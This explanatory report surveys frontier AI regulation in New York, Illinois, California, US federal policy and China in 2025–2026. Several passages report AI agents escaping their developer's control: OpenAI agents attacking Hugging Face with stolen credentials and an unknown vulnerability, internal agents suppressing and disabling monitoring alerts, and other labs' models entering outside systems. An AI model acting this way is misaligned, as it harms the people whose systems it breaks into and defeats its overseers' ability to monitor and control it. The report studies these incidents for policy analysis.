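Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would soften it. The original version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. It would also have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In March 2026 an amendment replaced the whole text with one much closer to SB 53, as the version published by the New York State Senate shows. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment also changed the definition of a large developer from one based on computing to one based on revenue.

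New York still requires more than California in some respects. Incident reports are due within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York also requires large developers to register with the state and supply corporate information, and a new office in its Department of Financial Services can write further rules. But New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protection, exempts universities, and applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

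Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call this a significant step beyond California's and New York's laws. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the company can impose security and confidentiality measures.

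| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |

An auditor who sees a company's full documents can catch a misleading public summary, while a California official who reads only the summary cannot. But the company chooses and pays its auditor. The audit also checks compliance with the framework requirements, so a company with a weak framework could follow it and pass.

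Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois (Dougherty (2026)). A company would find it hard to leave all three, and the laws are so similar that it can meet most of their requirements with one set of documents. The fines are a weaker incentive to comply. The higher fine in New York and Illinois is $3 million, which is one four-hundredth of the EU's maximum for the invented company with a turnover of $40 billion, although a state could fine the company for several violations at once.

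### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its safety framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that the framework required safeguards for such a model against misalignment, meaning a model's pursuit of aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving the developer. The group argued that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and so had failed to follow its own framework.

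Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that OpenAI denied breaking the law. OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and interpreted it as requiring the safeguards only for models that combined high cyber capability with the ability to work autonomously over long periods. It said it had no evidence that this model did.

It is hard to say who was right, because SB 53 makes a company's private document legally binding without any official interpretation of it. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project, but they also hesitate to punish someone for breaking an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI.

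The dispute also showed that companies have an incentive to make vague promises. The Attorney General can enforce a promise to apply a specific safeguard at a specific level of risk much more easily than a promise to take "appropriate measures". The legislature could reduce this problem by setting some minimum content itself, such as tests that every large developer must run. It would then have to keep those tests up to date, which is a good reason to leave the details to a regulator.

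### The Hugging Face break-in

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* gives the fullest official account of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. In it, the state alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), running on experimental models, acted together for about two and a half days. OpenAI itself disclosed the basic facts. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability.

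| Date in 2026 | Who learned or did what |
|---|---|
| July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| Days later | Hugging Face tells OpenAI, which says it had not known that it had lost control |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 22 August | News outlets report OpenAI's call for a stronger SB 53 |
| By early September | Attorney General Rob Bonta opens a formal investigation |
| About 30 September | Bonta serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
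| 16 November | Bonta sues OpenAI |

The victim therefore discovered the attack before OpenAI, whose models carried it out, did. The state alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI had ignored or missed signs that its agents had left the test environment and were misusing other people's resources. A duty to report within 15 days or 72 hours of discovery does not prevent this kind of delay, because the deadline does not start until the company notices.

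SB 53 did not cover the attack, Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI had lost control of its models, but nobody died or suffered bodily injury, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The best argument for a duty to report would have been the clause on models that deceive their developer, but a model can escape through a technical flaw without deceiving anyone. The state would also have had to show that the escape revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

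Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that leaving out incidents like this one had been a mistake.

In August, OpenAI also called for a change, saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had previously opposed the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It may have changed its mind after a frightening month, and it may also have preferred a new rule for every developer to a lawsuit against itself.

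The simplest amendment would drop the requirement that someone be killed or injured when a developer loses control of a model, and would count unauthorised access to someone else's computer as an incident. Developers would then file many more reports. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Many of those cases may have been minor. A sensible law could require developers to report immediately when an agent reaches an outside system and to list the other cases periodically, so that the state could see the pattern without investigating each case right away.

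A later incident comes closer to SB 53's existing definition. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as Bonta notes in the lawsuit. If they did this by deception, outside a test designed to provoke it, the incident would meet the definition if the behaviour also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI reported the incident to the Office of Emergency Services, because such reports are confidential.

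### Investigation and lawsuit

Bonta had some influence over OpenAI before the break-in. In 2025 he approved the company's restructuring in return for binding commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into incidents involving the company's models.

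A subpoena can demand emails, logs and internal test results, which is much more than an SB 53 report provides. In this case it seems to have produced less than Bonta wanted. According to the complaint, OpenAI provided public information, blog posts, redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and only high-level descriptions of selected incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company is accused of withholding details of "the full universe of incidents" it knew about.

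OpenAI disputes this account, and its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to share information with Bonta's office. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can publish a great deal about the incidents it selects while refusing to list the others. Vinyas (2026) writes in *Vinyas's Shortform* that, if the stonewalling allegations are correct, it is hard to believe that OpenAI's public statements about transparency are in good faith.

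The lawsuit is based on two older California laws rather than SB 53. The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance, and Vinyas's breakdown of the claims lists the same two. Under the Unfair Competition Law, Bonta alleges that OpenAI deceived the public about its safety practices and acted unfairly by developing highly capable models without matching safeguards. He also treats the agents' own conduct, such as using stolen credentials, as deception for which OpenAI is responsible.

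A public nuisance is something that harms or interferes with a considerable number of people at once, such as a factory that pollutes a neighbourhood. California has used its nineteenth-century public nuisance law against manufacturers of lead paint, but applying it to AI testing is new. Bonta argues that the testing endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. OpenAI can reply that the July attack hit one company, not a whole community. If a court accepted Bonta's argument, the state would gain considerable power over how companies test their models.

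Bonta's omission of SB 53 is striking because he accuses OpenAI of breaking its internal policies, and SB 53 penalizes large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks. But the policies in question may not be part of OpenAI's published framework. SB 53's ban on false statements also covers only statements about catastrophic risk or the company's compliance with its framework, so it might not cover a misleading claim about the security of a test environment.

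The remedies are probably just as important. SB 53 provides for fines, whereas Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct he considers unlawful. The older laws allow such orders, and their fines can also be large. The Unfair Competition Law limits fines to $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson on this basis, over its marketing of surgical mesh. If a court instead counted each of the 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000, compared with a possible $80 million under SB 53.

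The first large American case about agents that escaped their developer's control is not based on the law written for frontier AI. This is partly a sign that SB 53 is too narrow, since it does not require developers to report an escape that causes no casualties. It also shows that a disclosure law does not have to cover everything. A state can act under general laws against deception and dangerous conduct, and use a company's published safety promises as evidence against it. But this process is slow, starts only after the harm, and relies on a court that has to learn how AI testing works.

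Private groups cannot enforce SB 53. Four days before Bonta sued, several filed a case under the Unfair Competition Law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists further incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups argue that the companies have no realistic plan for preventing more harm. Private plaintiffs under this law must show that they themselves lost money or property, which may be difficult for advocacy groups.

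### Constitutional objections

American companies can also challenge disclosure laws under the First Amendment, which protects businesses as well as individuals against government orders to speak. But courts are more lenient when a state requires a business to disclose plain facts about its products. Under the Supreme Court's 1985 decision in *Zauderer*, such a requirement is valid if the information is factual and uncontroversial, and if the requirement is reasonably related to a legitimate state interest and not unduly burdensome.

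A model's release date and supported languages fit this rule. An assessment of whether the model could help someone kill 50 people is harder to classify, because it involves prediction and experts disagree. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, was sceptical of two California laws of this kind. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, it found that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached a similar conclusion about requiring online businesses to assess how their services might expose children to harmful content.

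California's best reply is that those laws made companies give opinions about other people's lawful speech, while SB 53 concerns weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and lets a company choose its own methods of assessment. This seems a good answer for most of the law. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are especially easy to defend, because they go to a state office in confidence, and businesses have filed similar reports about workplace accidents and dangerous chemicals for decades. The public summaries of risk assessments are harder to defend.

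The main test so far concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish information about their training data. xAI sued in December 2025, arguing mainly that the law compels speech and violates constitutional protections for trade secrets, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. In Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company is reported as saying that details about its datasets were valuable "precisely because they are not public". In March 2026 a federal district judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding xAI's claims about its secrets too general.

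That ruling is encouraging for SB 53, although a refusal to suspend a law is not a final judgment on it. SB 53 is also easier to defend against trade-secret claims, because it lets companies redact trade secrets, while AB 2013 has no comparable exception.

Another objection is that these laws interfere with commerce between the states, which the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate. Courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states or burden interstate trade excessively. Critics can argue that a few states are in effect making national policy, since no developer will train a separate model for each of them. Judging by the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison, California's law looks more vulnerable to this objection than New York's, because SB 53 is not limited to models developed or operated in the state and its drafters meant it to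 have effects beyond the state's borders.

The Supreme Court weakened this kind of objection in 2023, in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The court upheld the ban and refused to strike down a state law merely because it changed how businesses operated elsewhere. SB 53 imposes a lighter burden, since a company can comply by writing and publishing documents without changing its product. Most of the companies it affects are also based in California. The state would have a much weaker case against a Texas developer with no office, customers or servers in California.

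Even if the courts uphold all three laws, Congress can override them, because valid federal law prevails over state law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to limit the effect of state AI laws, partly through lawsuits by the Department of Justice.

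## The US federal government: from compulsory reports to voluntary commitments

For about a year, the US government could make AI companies report which models they planned to train next. President Joe Biden created this requirement in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He has since preferred voluntary commitments to federal rules, while trying to stop the states from making their own.

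### The duty to report planned training

Biden's order told the Department of Commerce to require reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The term meant a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. According to the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, these companies had to describe ongoing and planned training, say who held the model's weights, and explain how they protected the training and the weights from attackers. They also had to share the results of red-team (adversarial) tests, such as whether a model could copy itself, exploit software flaws or help someone make a biological weapon.

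The order set provisional thresholds until Commerce could write its own. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure California later adopted, and models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA with more than 10²³. Owners of large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and total computing power, even if they didn't train models themselves. The threshold for clusters was a theoretical speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, roughly that of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

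At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real training might run at 40% of that speed and take about a month. The government would therefore have learned from the cluster reports who could train a model above the threshold before anyone did so.

The Commerce Department sent a compulsory survey to developers on 26 January 2024. By September it had received the first answers from major developers and computing providers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. That month the department proposed to make the reports quarterly. Each report would cover the past quarter and plans for the next six months. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have to keep filing until it had confirmed seven times in a row that nothing had changed.

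This rule has come closer than any other American rule to making companies disclose their plans, but a planned training run is only part of a research plan. A company could report that it would train a large model in February without disclosing that it intended to use the model to automate its own research, unless the Commerce Department asked.

### The Defense Production Act as a legal basis

Biden had no AI statute, so the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that helps the president prepare industry to supply the military. The Act lets the president demand reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, including for studies of whether industry can support national defence. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison. An AI company could easily pay the fine, though its executives might worry about the prison term.

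Commerce argued that the armed forces and their suppliers would depend on these models, so the government had to know who was building them, whether they were reliable and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. The department promised to keep the answers confidential, as the Act requires.

Critics thought this stretched the law too far, and no court settled the question. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute at George Mason University, argued that earlier presidents had used the Act for shortages of physical goods and production crises, whereas Biden was using it to regulate an industry. The objection has some force, since a company's tests for biological misuse have little to do with its capacity to supply the army. But Commerce was only asking questions, which the Act plainly allows for industrial studies, not telling anyone what they could build.

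Commerce had not finalized its proposed rule when Trump revoked the order, so it had no rule to repeal. The same statute could support a new reporting duty under a later president, as long as Congress keeps renewing it. If the US joined a treaty to limit or monitor frontier AI, the government would need to know what its own companies were doing, and it could start asking them without waiting for a new law.

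### Preemption of state laws

Trump then turned to the states, signing the White House's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 11 December 2025. The order directs federal agencies to put pressure on states, because a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order. Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption, but this normally requires a statute or a regulation that a statute authorises.

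The Attorney General had to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had to list "onerous" state laws, including any that force developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment. States on the list were to lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

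Each of these has a legal weakness. The task force can argue that a state law violates free speech or burdens interstate commerce, but it can hardly argue that California's SB 53 conflicts with a federal frontier AI law, because none exists. Congress decides the conditions on federal grants, and the order applies the broadband penalty only as far as federal law allows. The FCC regulates communication by wire and radio, so it would have to explain why training a model counts as wire or radio communication.

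A statute would solve these problems, but Congress has not passed one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, which was still a proposal that summer. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that by the end of September Congress was at an impasse and Trump opposed federal AI legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in technology had made the recommendations of the House's AI task force outdated.

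The states have continued to act in the meantime. New York and Illinois have passed new laws, and California has sued OpenAI. The order may still have discouraged smaller or poorer states, which have more to lose from a cut in broadband funding and fewer lawyers to fight it.

The effect of preemption on disclosure would depend on what replaced the state laws. Congress could strengthen disclosure by adopting a nationwide reporting duty stricter than California's. If Congress only abolished the state laws, American developers would not have to give anyone in the United States a safety framework or an incident report. Under the December order, the national standard is meant to be "minimally burdensome", so the companies' duties would probably shrink.

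### Two interventions in the summer of 2026

The administration has sometimes acted more forcefully than its stated policy suggests. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the administration, fearing cyberattacks, twice restricted or delayed access to frontier models in the summer of 2026, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials continued to publicly reject anything like a drug regulator for AI, though some admitted privately that leaving companies entirely alone was no longer tenable.

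Its formal policy was much softer. Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed that June, created a category of "covered frontier models" that the government could examine for national security risks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes this oversight as voluntary and notes that the order does not require licensing or approval before release.

Informal intervention is quick, and in these two cases it kept a model from some of its users, which no American disclosure law can do. But companies cannot prepare for a standard that officials improvise, and the public does not learn what the officials found. Officials may also favour some companies over others. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) observes that Trump's supporters have made a bogeyman of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Published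 criteria would at least make it possible to tell whether the government was judging a model or punishing its maker.

### The three chief executives' plans

During the same few weeks, the heads of Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis), OpenAI (Sam Altman) and Anthropic (Amodei) each published a plan for regulating frontier AI. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, points out that all three want outsiders to test frontier models before release, whereas until now companies have mostly reported on themselves. They also want a single US-led body that sets standards, certifies compliance and can restrict access to models it considers too dangerous.

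They disagree about how much power the government should have. Each took an existing institution as a model.

| | Hassabis | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | FINRA, which supervises American stockbrokers | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft |
| Who runs it | The industry pays, the federal government oversees | A US-led international forum | A federal agency |
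| What it does | Reviews models before release | Certifies countries, companies and safety standards | Can block a release |
| How it compels | Voluntary at first, perhaps a condition of market access later | Withholds access to frontier models and markets | By law, from the first day |

Amodei's plan is the strictest and the hardest to achieve at present, because it needs an act of Congress. Hassabis's could start immediately. Axios reported that Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Elon Musk publicly praised it. Their approval may be partly because the first stage would be voluntary. FINRA is a stricter precedent than it sounds, because American brokers who deal with the public generally have to join and it can expel them from the business.

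Altman's plan is the only one that focuses mainly on other countries, and its leverage resembles the EU's. But a US-led forum would have little to offer China, which has its own models and would be unlikely to let Washington certify them.

A plan that focuses on release also misses companies' internal use of models before release. The July attack on Hugging Face involved experimental models, and either an aviation-style certificate or a voluntary review might have come too late.

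Critics also fear regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Certification would require lawyers, security teams and former officials, whom the three companies already employ and most start-ups do not. A high threshold would exempt most small firms, but not a start-up that wanted to challenge the three at the frontier. The companies may be right about testing, but their self-interest is a good reason to have someone else write the details.

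### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The White House adopted none of these plans. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump wants federal agencies to use for AI. The companies' signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the EU's Code of Practice, did not sign.

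The text takes up one page. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of it. Each company promises four "layers" of controls and audits:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways;
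- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes any problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later, but said they would follow them regardless.

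The commitment is broader in one respect than the laws described so far. It applies during training and explicitly includes unintended hacking, so it covers the sort of incident that fell outside SB 53 and perhaps outside the EU's AI Act. It followed a series of such incidents at the signatories. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had by then reported four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems, and Meta had disclosed a testing incident of its own.

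However, it provides almost no disclosure. The auditor's findings go to the company's own board, and the four layers do not require the company to publish them, send them to the government or tell a victim about an attack. The text also does not define independence or specify how often an audit must take place, and each company can choose its own auditor. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat from California, welcomed the audits but wanted the auditors to report to a federal agency, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). That change would let a regulator use audits that are otherwise an internal management tool.

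The document also states no consequences for a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He told reporters that outsiders would find it very hard to examine such complex models, and named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors. Duball notes that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies for deceiving the public. The FTC is the agency most obviously suited to enforcement, because a company that announces an audit and never arranges one may be deceiving its customers.

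State attorneys general can bring similar cases, and California already accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. The Joint Commitment could become evidence in such a lawsuit. But courts often treat vague words such as "robust" as sales talk, and a company could probably meet most of the commitments with very modest efforts.

The commitment adds no official penalty, so a company that breaks it risks only its reputation and a lawsuit of this kind. A breach is also unlikely to be detected when the auditor reports only to the board. A company might still comply because its managers believe in the controls or fear another hack, but such a company might have introduced the controls without the accord.

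David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argues that existing security laws already punish companies that neglect these problems. Safety advocates reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Both descriptions of the law are accurate. If courts made developers pay for all the damage their agents caused, the companies would have a strong reason to take care beforehand, but nobody yet knows how courts will treat damage by an agent that acted on its own. Amodei and Zuckerberg, who both signed the document, each described it as a start.

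### Measurements of voluntary disclosure

It is too early to measure compliance with the Joint Commitment, but companies made similar promises to the Biden White House in 2023. Sixteen companies eventually signed eight commitments, including testing models before release, protecting unreleased weights and reporting publicly on capabilities and limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and searched for public evidence that each company had met them.

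Companies earned, on average, just over half of the available points. OpenAI came first with 83%. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A zero means that two years after a public promise to the president, the company had disclosed no evidence that it was keeping it. The company may still have protected its weights, because the researchers could count only what it had disclosed.

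*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives AI developers one point for each of 100 items of information they disclose, on subjects such as training data, computing, risk tests and how people use the model. The average score was 37 in October 2023, rose to 58 in 2024 and fell to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

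Part of that fall comes from changes in the index. The researchers added harder questions and included more companies, such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the averages are not directly comparable. The range within a single year is more informative. IBM's 95 shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list and stay in business, although IBM does not compete at the frontier and has less to hide. The largest frontier developers scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but see no reward for a high one.

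Under the G7's Hiroshima framework, companies answer a common questionnaire about how they follow the G7's code of conduct, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes the answers. The first 20 or so reports appeared in 2025 and came from large developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, as well as from much smaller organisations. Companies describe their practices in their own words and the OECD does not inspect the systems behind the answers, so there are no scores to compare. The reports are useful for learning which practices are common, but they offer little help in judging whether a particular company tested a particular model properly.

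These results suggest that voluntary commitments have some value. Many companies published test results and invited outside testers before any law required it, and SB 53 mostly wrote existing practice into law. But companies disclosed least about training data, computing power and the security of model weights, which an inspector or a treaty partner would most want to know about.

### The case for voluntary rules

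The best argument for voluntary rules is speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not fine a model provider until August 2026. The Joint Commitment followed OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack by about two months. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard at their next meeting, while a legislature may take years to correct a compute threshold or a list of tests written into law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the commitment a positive step in many ways, though it leaves some questions open.

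But a company that signs a voluntary commitment quickly may not comply with it quickly, and it can easily weaken a voluntary standard as well as improve it. Congress could also make a law flexible by requiring independent audits and incident reports in a few sentences and letting an agency update the technical details, as it does for aircraft. Commerce acted fairly quickly under Order 14110, sending out its first compulsory survey less than three months after Biden signed it.

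The administration's main argument is that regulation makes American companies less competitive. The December order describes a race with adversaries that these companies will win only if they are free from "cumbersome regulation", and warns that 50 different state regimes would be especially hard on start-ups. This is a serious concern for AI law in general, but a weak objection to the frontier laws, which closely resemble one another and place their main duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

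A disclosure duty takes up some of a frontier developer's staff time and may expose a few embarrassing facts, but it does not take away chips or forbid a training run. Confidential reports to Commerce would not have told Chinese companies anything unless someone stole them. Theft is a real risk because a government file on every developer's plans and security would be an obvious target for spies, which is a reason to collect less information and guard it well.

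Competition also weakens voluntary promises. If one company delays a model to fix a safety problem and its rival does not, the careful company loses customers. A law that binds both removes this disadvantage, which may be why several chief executives have asked for one. Companies that agreed to slow down could breach antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, unless Congress or the government protected them.

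China requires companies to submit filings to the government before they can offer many AI services to the public. This counts against the claim that disclosure duties are causing American developers to lose to Chinese rivals, which would hold only if those rivals faced lighter duties.

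## China's filing rules and its proposal for a world AI organisation

In China, a company must file its chatbot with the government before opening it to the public, and officials can keep it off the market if they object to its answers. No American law goes that far, and even the EU lets companies release a general-purpose model without prior approval. China has no comprehensive AI law. Its regulators have written separate rules for different kinds of AI service, and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, oversees most of them.

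### The algorithm registry

The oldest of these rules took effect in March 2022 and covers algorithms that choose what people see, such as those in news feeds, short-video apps and online shops. According to Xie, Ren and Zhou's survey of Chinese AI law, *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a provider must register its algorithm and carry out a security assessment if the service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", which roughly means that people could use it to spread opinions or organise. Morrison Foerster traces the security assessment to a 2018 rule on forums, blogs and chat rooms. In January 2023 the registration duty expanded to cover synthetic text, voices, images and video, and the firms that supply the technology behind them.

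The company must register within ten working days after launch. It describes the algorithm and its use, and submits a short text for publication and a self-assessment report that stays with the regulator. A company that refuses to register risks a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000) and an order to stop updating its service.

### One filing, step by step

A generative AI product needs a further filing under the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this "dual filing": the company registers the algorithm with the central regulator and files the generative service with the regulator's provincial office.

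Suppose a company in Hangzhou has trained its own language model and wants to offer it as a free chatbot. The company first runs its own tests on the model. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, set out these tests in its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Services* of February 2024. The document is formally voluntary, but a company that ignored it would have trouble getting its filing accepted.

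| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

An acceptable answer must avoid 31 listed risks. The first group is largely political and includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, damaging the country's image and undermining national unity. The rest include discrimination, theft of business secrets and privacy violations. The last test in the table is meant to catch models that pass the others by refusing to discuss China at all.

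The company then sends its application to the provincial office, with the self-assessment report, the user agreement, the rules its staff followed when labelling data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. Officials also test the model themselves. People who knew the process told the Financial Times in 2024 that officials asked each model a long series of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the file to the national regulator for a final decision.

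After a successful filing, the regulator publishes the model's name, the company's name and a filing number. Apps that use the model must display its name and filing number. The authorities do not publish the test results or the details of the training data, so users learn that a chatbot passed but not how well. Firms that only build an app on another company's filed model complete a simpler registration with the local office.

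China's filing requirement works much like a licence, although the Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, suggests that the company only notifies the state. The regulator can order an unfiled service to suspend operations and can have a foreign one blocked. A company has almost no chance of evading the duty, because a service with millions of users can't hide from the regulator, and trying would put the company's whole Chinese market at risk. It could more easily get away with a false statement in its self-assessment.

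The regulator can also ask questions after launch. Under Article 19 of the Interim Measures, a provider under inspection must explain the sources, size and types of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithm works, and must give officials technical support. The European Commission has a similar power to request information, and officials in both systems have a duty of confidentiality.

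The latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), gives totals of 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by 31 October 2026. These are up from 748 and 435 at the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot were on the list by the spring of 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). Foreign companies also file. The American company Apple's AI service, Apple Intelligence, has completed a filing for tablets and laptops, according to a headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

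In September and October the regulator accepted 133 new services, more than two a day. Provincial offices share the work, but at that rate officials probably examine most models rather quickly.

### Severe risks, internal models and research

The filing tests mainly cover content and public order, and their pass marks reflect this. A model can answer 15 out of 300 forbidden questions, or one in twenty, and still pass. That rate is tolerable for insults or political jokes, where one bad answer does little damage, but it would be dangerous for questions about how to make a nerve agent.

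TC260 did mention such dangers in the introduction to its 2024 requirements. It asked companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for AI helping people with malware or with biological or chemical weapons. But it set no separate test or pass mark for these dangers.

China's filing rules largely do not cover internal models. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The Hangzhou company could therefore use an unreleased model for its own research without filing anything. The EU's law has a similar gap, but California's covers some internal use. The Chinese filing duty also depends on the service a company offers, so a very large training run does not trigger it on its own.

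Chinese companies must report some cybersecurity incidents much faster than SB 53 requires. Under rules in force since November 2025, most network operators have four hours to report a relatively serious one. But the rules mainly cover harm to an operator's own network, and it is uncertain whether a developer would have to report that its agent had broken into someone else's.

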